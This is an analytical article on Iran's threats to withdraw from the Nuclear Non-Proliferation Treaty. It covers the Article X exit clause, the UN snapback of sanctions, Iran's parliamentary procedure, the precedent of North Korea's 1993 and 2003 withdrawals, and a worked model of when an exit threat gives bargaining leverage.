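# Iran's threats to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as bargaining leverage

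## The treaty's exit clause, UN sanctions and who decides in Iran

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, commits all but five of its member states to give up nuclear weapons. Iran signed it in July 1968 and its parliament ratified it in February 1970, so Iran has been a member from the beginning. In recent years Iranian ministers and members of parliament have repeatedly said the country might leave, usually in response to sanctions or military strikes and often while making a demand. As far as public reporting shows, Iran has never sent the formal notice that leaving requires.

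Those statements are exit threats, in which a state says it will quit a treaty unless others do something or refrain from doing it. Their value as leverage, meaning their ability to obtain a concession the other side would not otherwise have made, depends partly on legal facts. The formal process for leaving the NPT is easy. Leaving would end some of Iran's obligations but not others, and many of the people in Tehran who call for it have no power to do it.

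### What the treaty exchanges

The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) publishes the full text of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, which has eleven short articles. The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which in practice means the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Every other state is a non-nuclear-weapon state, even if it builds nuclear weapons later.

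The non-nuclear states promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons (Article II) and to accept inspections of all their peaceful nuclear work (Article III). In return they get a right to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and a claim on the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and know-how (Article IV). The five nuclear-weapon states promise not to hand over weapons or help others build them, and all parties promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament (Article VI). The exchange is lopsided because the weapons pledge is a flat ban that inspectors can check, while the disarmament pledge only requires negotiation and has no deadline or inspections.

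Most of the quarrel with Iran has been about Article IV. Gas centrifuges enrich uranium by spinning it to raise its share of the isotope uranium-235. The same machines can make fuel for power stations or, if they run for longer, material for a bomb. Article IV protects peaceful uses of nuclear energy that conform with the pledge not to acquire nuclear weapons. The treaty never mentions enrichment, but Iran has long read Article IV as a right to enrich.

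Each non-nuclear state signs a safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), under which it declares its nuclear material and IAEA inspectors check its accounts. Iran's agreement took effect in 1974. According to *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026), a report by the Congressional Research Service, the US Congress's research arm, these checks in practice cover only what a government has declared. A further agreement, the Additional Protocol, gives inspectors wider access to look for anything undeclared. Iran signed one in 2003 but never ratified it. It applied the protocol voluntarily until 2006, resumed in 2016 and stopped again in February 2021.

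### Article X, part by part

The exit clause, the first paragraph of Article X, lets a party withdraw "if it decides that extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject matter have jeopardized its "supreme interests". The party must give all other parties and the UN Security Council three months' notice, and the notice must include a statement of those events.

The exit clause lets a state withdraw "if it decides" that its interests are in jeopardy, and the treaty names no court or committee to check that judgement.

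The phrase about subject matter is the only real limit on the reasons a state may give. A change of government or a fishing dispute would not qualify. Air strikes on inspected nuclear sites clearly relate to the treaty's subject. Economic sanctions are a harder case, because only some of them respond to the nuclear programme. The German broadcaster DW's *Will Iran withdraw from nuclear non-proliferation treaty?* (2026) quoted Ebrahim Rezaei, a member of the Iranian parliament's security commission, as calling withdrawal the "best response" to US economic pressure. That reason fits the clause rather badly, but nobody could have stopped Iran from using it.

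The treaty does not define "supreme interests." The ordinary meaning of the words suggests something close to national survival, but here too the departing state decides whether its situation qualifies.

The three-month withdrawal period begins only when the state notifies every other party and the Security Council. A minister's speech or a vote in parliament does not start it. Until the period ends, the state remains a full member with all its duties. The treaty has no rule on whether a state may suspend its notice or take it back. This mattered when North Korea, the only state ever to announce its withdrawal, used the clause.

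The statement of reasons puts a claim on record that other governments can dispute, but they cannot reject it in any way that has legal effect.

A state can leave the treaty without anyone's approval. The Security Council receives notice of the withdrawal and may respond with its own measures, but the treaty gives it no power to block the exit.

Several governments have wanted to tighten the exit clause, but its wording has not changed since 1968. The second paragraph of Article X called for a conference after twenty-five years to decide how long the treaty should last, and in 1995 the parties extended it indefinitely. Iran's membership therefore has no end date.

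### What would change on the day of exit

Iran's NPT pledge not to build nuclear weapons would end after the three-month notice period, though building a bomb might still breach other obligations.

IAEA inspections would lose their legal basis when Iran's withdrawal took effect. Article 26 of the safeguards agreement, reproduced in the IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement Between Iran and the Agency* (1974), keeps the agreement in force "as long as Iran is party to the Treaty", so Iran would not have to denounce it separately. The IAEA's Board of Governors found Iran in noncompliance with the agreement in September 2005 and again in June 2025, but it could not make such a finding about Iran's conduct after the agreement ended.

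Article 23 of Iran's 1974 safeguards agreement with the IAEA suspended the country's older safeguards agreements for as long as the 1974 one is in force, but kept in force Iran's promise not to use the items they covered for any military purpose. If the 1974 agreement ended, the IAEA could argue that the older ones had revived. They would be a poor substitute for full safeguards, because they would cover only particular supplied items, and it is unclear whether anything under them still matters after half a century.

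Two other constraints would survive in a stronger form. The first is the Security Council. Between 2006 and 2010 it adopted resolutions that required Iran to suspend enrichment and cooperate with the IAEA. UN members must carry out such decisions because they are UN members, so leaving the NPT would not release Iran from any that are in force. (Whether these are in force is itself in dispute, for reasons that the next part explains.)

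The other is the supply rule in Article III, which forbids parties to provide nuclear material or specialised equipment to *any* non-nuclear-weapon state unless safeguards apply to the material. Outside the treaty, Iran would still be a non-nuclear-weapon state, given the 1967 cut-off. Russia, which works with Iran at the Bushehr power plant, would still be a party, so it could keep supplying fuel only under a new safeguards arrangement. Behrooz Bayat, a former IAEA consultant, told DW, more cautiously, that withdrawal could make civilian cooperation much harder, politically and legally, and that lawyers would have to assess the existing agreements one by one.

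Withdrawal would change less in practice than in law, because Iran has already cut inspections or broken nuclear limits while staying in the treaty. President Masoud Pezeshkian signed a law in July 2025 that suspended IAEA inspectors' access, and the Congressional Research Service reports that the agency has stopped almost all safeguards work in Iran since the United States and Israel attacked on 28 February 2026. Membership still matters because it obliges Iran to accept the inspections it is not allowing.

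### The 2015 deal and the return of sanctions

Many of Iran's threats concerned a different agreement, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), which it concluded in July 2015 with China, France, Germany, Russia, Britain and the United States. Under the JCPOA, Iran accepted limits that the NPT does not contain, such as keeping no more than 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium and enriching to no more than 3.67 percent (weapons-grade material is around 90 percent). It also agreed to apply the Additional Protocol. In exchange, the UN sanctions ended in January 2016, and the United States and the European Union lifted many of their own.

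Iran could stop complying with the JCPOA much more easily than it could leave the NPT under Article X. Paragraph 26 of the deal records Iran's position that new or restored sanctions would be grounds to stop performing its commitments "in whole or in part". President Hassan Rouhani relied on that paragraph in May 2019, a year after the United States left the deal and announced that its sanctions would return. Iran could thus drop one limit at a time without notifying the Security Council or leaving the NPT.

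The Security Council had endorsed the deal in Resolution 2231, and the drafters built into it a way to bring the UN sanctions back. Diplomats call it snapback, although the word does not appear in the resolution. The text is in the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015), and it works like this:

1. A state that takes part in the JCPOA notifies the Council of something that it "believes constitutes significant non-performance" of the deal.
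2. The Council then has thirty days to vote on a draft resolution that would *continue* the sanctions relief. If no member has put a draft forward within ten days, the Council's president must do it.
3. To pass, the draft needs nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member.
4. If it does not pass, the six earlier sanctions resolutions apply again from midnight GMT after the thirtieth day. The complaining state can halt the process before then by telling the Council that the matter is resolved.

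Russia or China could normally veto new sanctions on Iran. In the second step, however, the vote is on keeping the sanctions relief, so a veto by Britain, France or the United States is enough to end it, as Grajewski (2025) explained in *The Countdown to Prevent Another Iranian Nuclear Crisis Just Began* for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. The word "believes" in the first step, like "decides" in Article X, let each side act on its own judgement.

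Snapback was due to expire on 18 October 2025, ten years after the deal's formal adoption. Under paragraph 8 of the resolution, all its provisions would end on that date and the Council would stop considering the Iranian nuclear issue, unless the old sanctions had already returned (paragraph 9). So Britain, France and Germany, which act together on Iran as the E3, had to use the mechanism before then.

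They sent their complaint on 28 August 2025. On 26 September the Council rejected a Russian and Chinese draft that would have put the matter off until 18 April 2026, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Security Council Resolution on Technical Extension of Resolution 2231* (2025). The sanctions returned the next day because the Council had not voted to keep the relief in place. JURIST's *UN Security Council revives Iran sanctions after breaches of nuclear non-proliferation treaty* (2025) reported that the Council had reimposed them after "determining" that Iran was in significant non-performance, but the resolution did not require the Council to determine anything.

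Iran and Russia deny that the step was valid. One objection, set out in a letter circulated by the United Nations (2025), is that a complaint can go to the Council only after a referral under the JCPOA's own dispute procedure. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, also argued that the E3 had given up their standing as participants by supporting or accepting the military strikes of June 2025. If the objectors are right, the UN sanctions did not return and Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October. On the E3's view, the resolution did not expire. The text of paragraph 11 favours the E3 on whether a referral must come first, since it mentions only a notification by a participant, but the preceding paragraph encourages participants to settle disputes through the JCPOA's procedures first.

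The restored UN resolutions order Iran to stop enriching uranium, ban nuclear-related sales to it, freeze the assets of people and companies in its nuclear programme, and restrict trade in heavy weapons. Grajewski thought the effect would be more political than economic, because US sanctions already blocked most trade with Iran.

Snapback takes thirty days and withdrawal under Article X takes three months, so a notice of withdrawal sent on the day of the E3's complaint would have taken effect two months after the sanctions returned. Iran could therefore leave the NPT in retaliation for snapback, but only the threat of leaving could prevent it, and only if that threat changed minds before the thirty days ended.

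### How a withdrawal bill travels through Tehran

Withdrawal comes up most often in the Iranian parliament, the Majlis, where either the government or a group of at least fifteen members can introduce a bill. *The Rules of Procedure of the Islamic Parliament of Iran*, Iran Data Portal's English version of the Majlis's rules as amended to June 2013, has a chapter on treaties that covers approving and joining them but has no procedure for leaving one. A withdrawal bill therefore seems to follow the ordinary legislative process. It goes to a committee, then to the floor for a vote on the general idea, back to the committee, and to the floor again for a vote on each article.

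Members can speed this up by attaching an urgency grade, which the press reports as single, double or triple urgency. The grade needs its own vote.

| Grade | Ground in the rules | Vote needed for the grade | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The normal case | None | Committee and two readings |
| Single | A pressing need that puts the bill ahead of other business | Majority of those taking part | Committee takes it out of turn; one reading |
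| Double | Likely damage, or an opportunity about to pass | Two thirds | On the agenda within 72 hours, with or without a committee report |
| Triple | A vital emergency and certain damage | Two thirds of members present | Debate and vote in the same sitting, no committee stage |

The government or fifteen members can also ask the Majlis to lower or remove a bill's urgency grade.

Iranian media reported that the March 2026 bill would move "with triple urgency", according to *Iran Threatens to Withdraw from the NPT* (Flatoff, 2026), an article in the Arms Control Association's magazine. At that point the Majlis had not met in person since the war began on 28 February. Under the rules, a bill has no urgency grade until members vote for one, so unless they had found another way to vote, "triple urgency" was still only what the sponsors wanted.

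A bill's urgency grade also does not reduce what happens after the vote. VOA's *Iran's Parliament Votes to Change Electoral Law* (2004) describes the Majlis using triple urgency, which VOA said the Majlis kept for times of serious political danger, for a change meant to stop the Guardian Council from disqualifying certain election candidates. The change needed the Guardian Council's approval to take effect.

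The Guardian Council reviews everything the Majlis passes for conformity with the constitution and with Islam. Iran Data Portal's *The Guardian Council* lists its members as six experts in constitutional law and six in Islamic law, with the Islamic law experts appointed by the Supreme Leader, Iran's highest authority. When a bill has double or triple urgency, the rules expect council members to attend the sitting, presumably so that they can rule quickly. If they object, the bill goes back to the Majlis, and if the Majlis insists, another appointed body, the Expediency Council, settles the matter. Iran Daily's *Iran-Turkey rail cooperation bill referred to Expediency Council for arbitration* reports a deadlock over something as small as the phrase "qualified staff" in an agreement on border stations. Once approved, a law goes to the president for signature.

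The Majlis can pass a law telling the government to leave the NPT, but it cannot give notice of withdrawal itself. Under Article X, the state must give notice, which in practice means a letter from the government. The three-month notice period starts with that letter, not when the law passes.

Others would make the decision behind the letter. The president chairs the Supreme National Security Council, which includes the heads of the branches of government, senior commanders and key ministers. Article 176 of the constitution, in the Iran Chamber Society's translation, makes the council responsible for safeguarding the national interest and sovereignty, and its decisions take effect once the Supreme Leader has confirmed them. *Iran and the NPT*, a timeline from the United States Institute of Peace, describes a bill's route through two readings and the Guardian Council, but adds that the Supreme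 Leader has the final say on the nuclear programme.

Majlis votes can still matter. In November 2005 the Majlis passed a bill that required the government to stop applying the Additional Protocol if the IAEA referred Iran to the Security Council. The IAEA did so in February 2006, and Iran announced soon afterwards that it would stop. But the leadership was willing to take that step, and the bill did not affect ordinary inspections under the safeguards agreement.

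It is less clear whether the leadership could leave the treaty without the Majlis. The Majlis ratified it in 1970, so arguably only a law could undo that, and a cautious government would probably want one. A Supreme Leader who had decided to leave would probably have little trouble getting the law passed.

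## North Korea's withdrawal notices, 1993 to 2003

North Korea gave notice under Article X in March 1993, then suspended the notice a day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving, and in October 2006 it tested a nuclear weapon. People arguing about an Iranian exit often cite this history, but they tend to treat the two episodes as one, although North Korea used its notice to bargain in 1993 and left in 2003.

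### The inspection dispute

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985, reportedly because the Soviet Union would not otherwise sell it power reactors (it never got them). According to Fischer (1997), in *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA*, an excerpt from a history that the IAEA published, the country brought its safeguards agreement into force nearly five years later than the treaty allows. In May 1992 it declared its nuclear material and facilities, including a small reactor it had built itself at Yongbyon, two much larger reactors under construction, and a reprocessing plant, which separates plutonium from used reactor fuel. Plutonium, like highly enriched uranium, can fuel a bomb.

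North Korea showed the inspectors less than 100 grams of plutonium and said it had reprocessed fuel only once, in 1990. The inspectors' samples pointed to several rounds of reprocessing, so North Korea had separated more plutonium than it admitted, though the IAEA could not tell whether the difference was grams or kilograms. The United States then gave the agency satellite images of two undeclared structures at Yongbyon that looked like stores for nuclear waste. Any waste there could have shown how much plutonium North Korea had separated.

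On 9 February 1993 Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, asked for access to both sites. He relied on the safeguards agreement's provision for special inspections, which the agency can request when a state's information and routine visits are not enough. North Korea refused, saying that the sites were military and that the request drew on a third party's intelligence. On 25 February the IAEA's Board of Governors called access "essential and urgent" and told Blix to report back within a month.

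### The notice of March 1993

The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) reprints the letters that followed. On 10 March North Korea's atomic energy minister wrote that he could not consider receiving inspectors, because the United States and South Korea had resumed Team Spirit, a large joint exercise, and his country was in a state of "semi-war". Two days later the government declared that it was withdrawing from the NPT to defend its supreme interests.

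North Korea gave two main reasons for withdrawing. It argued that Team Spirit was a rehearsal for nuclear war and that the special inspection would open its military sites to an enemy's spies. It added that its position would not change until the United States stopped its nuclear threats and the IAEA's staff became impartial again. The notice that announced the withdrawal therefore also set conditions for cancelling it. When 130 Iranian lawmakers called for withdrawal, as Tehran Times' *130 Iranian lawmakers call for legal process to withdraw from NPT* reported, they too accused the IAEA of letting its inspections serve espionage. They could also cite actual attacks on nuclear sites, which North Korea could not.

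Blix replied on the day of the announcement that the safeguards agreement stayed in force until the withdrawal took effect, three months later. North Korea still refused the inspectors, although it was obliged to admit them during the notice period. On 1 April the Board found North Korea in noncompliance and reported it to the Security Council.

The same day, Russia, Britain and the United States, the treaty's three depositaries (the governments that hold its formal documents), issued a statement on the notice. Their ambassadors circulated the statement in *Letter dated 2 April 1993 addressed to the Secretary-General* (Batsanov, Weston and Ledogar, 1993). The three governments questioned whether North Korea's reasons were "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject, and noted that they had already given the country security assurances as a non-nuclear member. They asked it to retract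 the announcement but did not claim that the notice was void.

On 11 May the Security Council called on North Korea to comply with its safeguards agreement but attached no penalty. Thirteen members voted in favour, and China and Pakistan abstained. With a month of the notice period left, neither the Council's request nor the doubts expressed by the three depositaries had changed North Korea's position.

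### The talks in New York

American and North Korean officials began talks in New York on 2 June, ten days before the withdrawal was due to take effect. Robert Gallucci, a US assistant secretary of state, and Kang Sok-ju, North Korea's first vice foreign minister, led the delegations. *VOA Note #13* (Quinones, 2008) gives the best account of the last two days. Quinones was the American note-taker, but he wrote it fifteen years later and plainly admired Gallucci.

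According to Quinones, Kang stalled on 10 June, hoping a last-minute crisis would bring further concessions. Gallucci offered nothing more and claimed he had no authority to change his instructions. By evening Kang had exactly what Gallucci had offered that morning: a joint statement, a pledge not to threaten force, and a promise not to strike first with nuclear weapons while North Korea stayed in the NPT. Washington already made that last promise to every member of the treaty.

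Quinones writes that Washington feared other states would follow North Korea out of the treaty and the non-proliferation system might start to break down. The United States wanted North Korea to promise to keep full safeguards and stay in the treaty. On 11 June another North Korean diplomat, Li Yong-ho, suggested that his country "suspend" its withdrawal instead, and Gallucci accepted this in exchange for the promise on safeguards.

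In the *Joint Statement of the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (1993), North Korea and the United States agreed to principles such as assurances against the threat and use of force, including nuclear weapons, and "impartial application of fullscope safeguards". They also agreed to keep talking "on an equal and unprejudiced basis". North Korea unilaterally suspended its withdrawal for "as long as it considers necessary".

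President Clinton called the suspension a "first but vital step" in his *Statement on Nuclear Nonproliferation Talks with North Korea* (Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents, 1993). The Los Angeles Times' *N. Korea Halts Pullout From Nuclear Treaty* (1993) reported that North Korea had bowed to American pressure, which seems about half right. North Korea had stopped its exit in return for assurances that required little of the United States. But it had also turned a dispute with the IAEA, in which the Board was united against it, into direct negotiations with the United States, and it had kept the right to decide when the suspension would end.

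North Korea gained another concession after the press conference. In a corner of the room, Kang told Gallucci that the talks could go no further if the Americans kept using the term "special inspection", because the North Korean military would never accept one. Gallucci agreed not to use it in any future statement or agreement. The dispute had begun over a special inspection, so the concession mattered more than most of what the two governments had just published.

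### From the suspension to the Agreed Framework

North Korea's status was now uncertain. Other governments and the IAEA treated it as an ordinary member that had postponed its withdrawal, but North Korea claimed a special position. In a text that the UN Security Council (1994) circulated, it argued that its safeguards agreement had been "as good as suspended" since 12 June 1993, the day the withdrawal was to take effect, and that any inspections since then were a matter of goodwill. It let inspectors maintain cameras and seals but not carry out full inspections. Blix reported in December 1993 that such limited checks gave no meaningful assurance.

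The crisis was at its worst in May 1994, when North Korea hastily unloaded the fuel from the Yongbyon reactor in a way that destroyed the evidence of how long the fuel had been there. The IAEA lost its best remaining chance to work out how much plutonium North Korea had already made, and the unloaded fuel contained more. On 10 June the IAEA's Board suspended most technical aid to North Korea, which quit the agency three days later. This was separate from leaving the NPT, and in the agency's view the safeguards agreement remained binding. The United States proposed UN sanctions, and North Korea repeated a warning that sanctions would mean war.

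The United States was also planning air strikes on Yongbyon. *Why North Korea Got the Bomb (And Iran Did Not, for Now)* (Park and Kidron, 2026) describes how South Korea's president, Kim Young-sam, summoned the US ambassador and then pleaded with Clinton not to attack, arguing that a war would kill countless people and ruin the economy. Much of this account comes from Kim's memoir, in which he takes credit for stopping the strikes. Others have put more weight on Clinton's own fear of escalation. Former president Jimmy Carter went to Pyongyang in mid-June and returned with the outline of a deal.

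The two governments signed the Agreed Framework on 21 October 1994. Its main terms were these:

| Subject | North Korea's part | The United States' part |
|---|---|---|
| Reactors | Freeze, and eventually dismantle, the Yongbyon reactor, the two larger unfinished ones and the related plants, including the reprocessing plant | Organise a consortium to supply two light-water reactors, with a target date of 2003 |
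| Energy in the meantime | Forgo power from the frozen reactors | Arrange supplies of heavy fuel oil |
| Unloaded fuel | No reprocessing in North Korea | Help to find ways of storing and disposing of it |
| Inspections | Let the IAEA monitor the freeze at once, but comply fully with safeguards only before key reactor parts arrived | None |
| Treaty and security | Remain a party to the NPT | Give formal assurances against the threat or use of nuclear weapons |

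Both sides also promised to ease trade restrictions and move towards diplomatic relations. Light-water reactors run on low-enriched uranium, which North Korea would have had to import. The reactors would cost about $4 billion, and South Korea was to pay more than half.

### Did the notice or the plutonium obtain the deal?

North Korea claimed that it could revive its withdrawal notice at any time, so the threat of withdrawal remained throughout these negotiations. Most of the evidence suggests, however, that the United States signed the Agreed Framework because of the plutonium programme rather than to keep North Korea in the treaty.

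The United States offered North Korea more in 1994, when the withdrawal notice was dormant, than in June 1993, when it was a day from taking effect. The 1993 offer was a joint statement and an assurance that the United States gave to everyone. By the time of the 1994 offer of two power stations and years of oil, North Korea had removed a reactor's worth of plutonium-bearing fuel from the core and had a working reprocessing plant. Its capacity to produce plutonium was also set to grow. Fischer estimates that one of the unfinished reactors, due in 1995, could have produced 40 to 50 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for five to ten warheads.

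The terms support the same conclusion. Each of the expensive American promises made up for something North Korea would give up at Yongbyon, with new reactors replacing the old ones and oil replacing the electricity they would have generated. Fischer concludes that the United States paid for an end to plutonium separation and accepted not knowing how much North Korea had already separated. He adds that Washington would not have allowed further separation even if North Korea had declared it all and put it under safeguards. The NPT does not forbid separation under safeguards. If Fischer is right, the United States was buying something that full compliance with the treaty would not have given it, so removing the threat to leave the treaty can't have been its main purpose.

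The notice did bring about the talks, and the same two men who led them negotiated the final deal. The *Agreed Framework Between the United States of America* (1994) opens by reaffirming the principles of June 1993. The notice probably also helped delay the inspection of the two waste sites, which Blix had wanted in February 1993 and which the Framework put off for at least five years. And since the treaty's members were due to decide in 1995 whether to extend it, a North Korean promise to remain had some value to Washington. Perhaps the fuel crisis of 1994 would have forced negotiations without any notice. It seems very unlikely that the notice alone, from a country with no reactor, would have brought in $4 billion of power stations.

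Critics in the United States said at the time that North Korea was profiting from a promise to stop doing what it should never have done, and that other states would copy it. Fischer records this objection but thought the deal was justified if it ended the weapons programme, which it did not.

### The exit of 2003

The reactors were years behind schedule when workers poured the first concrete in August 2002. That October the United States said North Korean officials had admitted to a programme to enrich uranium for weapons. The consortium stopped the oil shipments from December. The IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* gives the dates of North Korea's response. North Korea ended the freeze on 13 December, began cutting seals and disabling cameras on 22 December, and ordered the inspectors out on 27 December. On 10 January 2003 it announced that its withdrawal from the NPT would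 take effect the next day.

North Korea argued that it had already served all but one day of the three-month notice period in 1993 and only had to wait out the last day. Its state news agency, KCNA (2003), wrote of a decision to "completely withdraw", which fits the idea that the country had been partly outside the treaty for ten years. As in 1993, North Korea blamed US hostility and called the IAEA a US tool.

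There are good objections to the one-day notice. The treaty doesn't mention pausing a notice, so one can argue that North Korea cancelled its notice in June 1993 and had to start again. In 1994 it promised to "remain" a party, which suggests it did not think it was a day away from leaving. The three-month notice period also exists to give other governments time to respond, and one day is too short for that. Flatoff states that North Korea withdrew illegally, without proper notice. However, the United States had agreed to a statement that let North Korea suspend its withdrawal for as long as it saw fit. Gallucci had wanted a promise to stay in the treaty, but to meet the deadline he accepted the weaker word "suspend", which North Korea relied on ten years later.

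If the January 2003 announcement counts as a new notice, the dispute concerned a difference of only three months, and the exit took effect on 10 April at the latest. The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament research group, wrote that the date passed "not with a diplomatic bang but a whimper". The IAEA's Board had referred the matter to the Security Council on 12 February. After consultations on 9 April, the Council's members expressed "concern" and said they would keep following events. China, which can veto any Council resolution, opposed a condemnation.

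The treaty's members, its depositaries and the Security Council have never issued an agreed statement on whether North Korea is still a member, and the IAEA says it cannot decide who belongs to a treaty it is not a party to. Most governments treat North Korea as having left. If it never gave valid notice, it is still a member and has been in breach for more than two decades, but this has made no practical difference.

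North Korea returned to negotiations, and in September 2005 it agreed in talks with five other governments to give up its nuclear programme in exchange for aid and security guarantees. It reported its first nuclear test on 9 October 2006. Five days later, almost four years after North Korea's exit from the NPT, the Council imposed sanctions and demanded that it return to the treaty.

### What people conclude about Iran

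One lesson people draw is that a withdrawal notice can bring an adversary into negotiations, as it did in 1993. In January 2003 the broadcaster RFE/RL described the new announcement as more of the same "tried-and-true" brinkmanship, but this time North Korea never reversed its withdrawal. The 1993 notice worked as leverage partly because the United States did not yet know how little North Korea would accept to suspend it.

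The other lesson is that a state can leave the treaty and then build a bomb. *Has Iran Learned the North Korea Lesson* (2026), an opinion piece on Antiwar.com, argues that the exit clearly helped North Korea's weapons programme grow, and that Iran's leaders would be obtuse not to want a similar deterrent. The second claim may well describe how some in Tehran think. *North Korea is relieved its nuclear weapons have prevented a fate like Iran's* (Kuhn, 2026), a report for the US broadcaster NPR, describes Kim Jong Un as drawing the same lesson from the attacks on Iran. The claim about the exit is weaker, because leaving freed North Korea from legal duties it was already ignoring. It had separated its first plutonium while it was a member, and it had restarted its programme and expelled the inspectors two weeks before it left.

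Iran would also be leaving the treaty in much worse conditions than North Korea did. North Korea had a large conventional army and artillery within range of Seoul, and South Korea's government was not willing to risk a war. Park and Kidron think this is the main reason North Korea got the bomb, and they contrast South Korea with Israel, which was willing to use force against Iraq, Syria and Iran and accept the consequences. Their explanation may be too simple, since it gives little weight to American decisions, but South Korea and Israel did differ in this way. Iran's ability to hit Israel and the Gulf states with missiles did not prevent the attacks of 2025 or 2026.

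China has had a defence treaty with North Korea since 1961 and shares a long border with it, so a war there would have directly affected China. It has no such commitment to Iran. China and Russia could block new Security Council sanctions after an Iranian exit, much as China shielded North Korea in 2003, but in the E3's view snapback has already restored the old ones. In one respect, Iran therefore risks less by leaving than North Korea did, because it has fewer UN penalties left to fear.

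The three-month notice period would be the most dangerous part of an Iranian withdrawal. North Korea got through its notice period in 1993 while other governments argued over wording. DW reports that analysts worry Israel and the United States would take an Iranian notice as a sign that a bomb was coming, and would have three months to act.

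## How a threat to leave a treaty can produce or lose leverage

Iran has never sent a notice of withdrawal, so anything it has gained or lost by talking about leaving came from threats alone. Much of the theory of threats between states goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling, who distinguished two kinds in *Arms and Influence* (1966). A deterrent threat is meant to stop an opponent from doing something. An example is a warning to the E3 that Iran will leave the NPT if they trigger snapback. A compellent threat is meant to make an opponent do something, such as lift existing sanctions.

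Schelling thought compellence was usually harder than deterrence, because a government that gives in to a compellent threat has to do something visible, often by a deadline, which looks like surrender. A government that gives in to a deterrent threat does nothing, and can claim that it never meant to act. He also argued that a threat needs to come with a promise not to carry it out if the opponent complies, because an opponent who expects to suffer either way has no reason to give in.

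In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that members of a declining organisation can quit, which he called exit, or stay and push for change, which he called voice. Exit often weakens voice, since the members who care most about quality may be the first to leave. But the possibility of exit can also strengthen voice, because an organisation has more reason to listen to a member who might leave. The threat is most effective when the member would prefer to stay but is able to leave.

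Helfer's *Exiting Treaties* (2005) applies this idea to treaties, arguing that states sometimes leave, or threaten to leave, to gain more say over an agreement. The United States quit the International Labour Organization and the UN's cultural agency, UNESCO, in the 1970s and 1980s, withdrew its funding, and later rejoined both. The Warsaw Convention, which governs airlines' liability, offers a closer parallel to an Article X notice. The United States gave notice that it would quit the convention, then withdrew the notice once it had won the changes it wanted.

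Helfer also distinguishes exit from breach. States often break treaties in secret, whereas a formal exit is public and lawful, and the treaty's penalties no longer apply to a state that has properly left. Between the two he places the "noisy" breach, an open violation meant to force a change in the rules. He expects this to harm the state more than an exit threat would, because other members may lawfully retaliate. Iran's reduced cooperation with the IAEA looks a lot like a noisy breach. It's doubtful that Helfer's ranking holds for the NPT, where other governments may find a formal exit more alarming than years of open violations.

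A state that leaves also gives up its seat at the treaty's conferences, so threatening to leave can strengthen its influence there only while it is still a member.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented and are not estimates about Iran. A state threatens to leave a treaty unless its opponent makes a concession. The opponent thinks that exit would do it 100 units of harm and is 50 percent likely if it does nothing, so the expected harm from doing nothing is 50. Conceding would do it 40 units of harm, and launching a military strike would do it 60. If either conceding or striking would remove the risk of exit, conceding is the least harmful option and the threat works.

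If the opponent would lose only 25 by striking, it strikes. The threat has then backfired, because the opponent had less reason to attack before the other state threatened to leave the treaty.

But a strike may fail to prevent the exit, or even provoke it. If there is still a 30 percent chance that the state leaves after a strike, the opponent's expected loss from striking rises by 30 to 55, and conceding again has the smallest expected loss.

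| Opponent's choice | Strike costs 60 | Strike costs 25 | Strike costs 25, with a 30 percent chance of exit afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Concede | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Strike | 60 | 25 | 55 |
| Cheapest | Concede | Strike | Concede |

More generally, let L be the opponent's loss if the state leaves, C the cost of the concession and S the cost of a strike. The chance of exit is p if the opponent waits, q after a strike and r after a concession. The expected costs are:

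- waiting: p × L
- striking: S + q × L
- conceding: C + r × L

The threat obtains a concession only if the last of these is the smallest. The example sets r at zero, which favors the threatening state. If the opponent thought there was a 20 percent chance of exit even after it conceded, its loss from conceding would be 60, and waiting would be better. Conceding only reduces the chance of exit by p minus r, so the opponent will not concede if that reduction is small. This calculation illustrates Schelling's point about promises.

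Small changes in the other numbers can also change the opponent's choice. With the concession at 40, the opponent prefers to wait if it thinks exit is less than 40 percent likely. With the strike at 25, it prefers conceding to striking only if the strike would leave more than a 15 percent chance of exit. A state that expects an attack therefore has a reason to insist that it would leave if attacked, which gives its opponent a reason to doubt the threat.

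Governments do not know the numbers in this example, and the two sides will disagree about them. A concession may also invite further demands, which would make the loss from it greater than 40.

### When the threat is credible

A threat's credibility is how likely the opponent thinks the state is to carry it out if refused, which is 50 percent in the example. A rational opponent should ask whether the state would be better off leaving than staying without the concession, given the risk of attack during the notice period.

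Suppose, again with invented numbers, that being outside the treaty is worth 20 more to the state than remaining a member without the concession, and that an attack would do it 80 in damage. If giving notice raises the chance of an attack from 10 to 50 percent, the extra expected damage is 32 (40 percent of 80). The state would lose by leaving, so its threat is not credible. If an attack is already 50 percent likely and notice raises this to 60 percent, the extra expected damage is only 8, and the state would gain by leaving.

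A threat to leave the treaty is more credible when leaving would add little to the risks a state already faces. Governments that attack a member, or seem likely to, therefore make its threat more credible, because membership no longer protects it much. But military strikes may also destroy the facilities that would have made leaving worthwhile, so an attack could raise or lower the threat's credibility overall.

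A state that has already shut out inspectors gains less by leaving the treaty, because it has escaped much of the burden of membership. Its opponent also loses less, since the inspections have stopped. Iran may therefore have weakened its threat to leave by reducing cooperation first, though its remaining legal pledge not to build a weapon still has some value to others.

A threat can have some force even if the state would not deliberately carry it out. Schelling wrote of threats that leave something to chance, where a crisis might get out of everyone's control. A parliament that rushes through a withdrawal bill, or public anger after an attack, could push a government into an exit it did not plan, and the opponent only has to believe that this might happen. Iran's parliament, the Majlis, can't send the withdrawal notice itself, so outsiders should give this possibility less weight but perhaps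 not ignore it.

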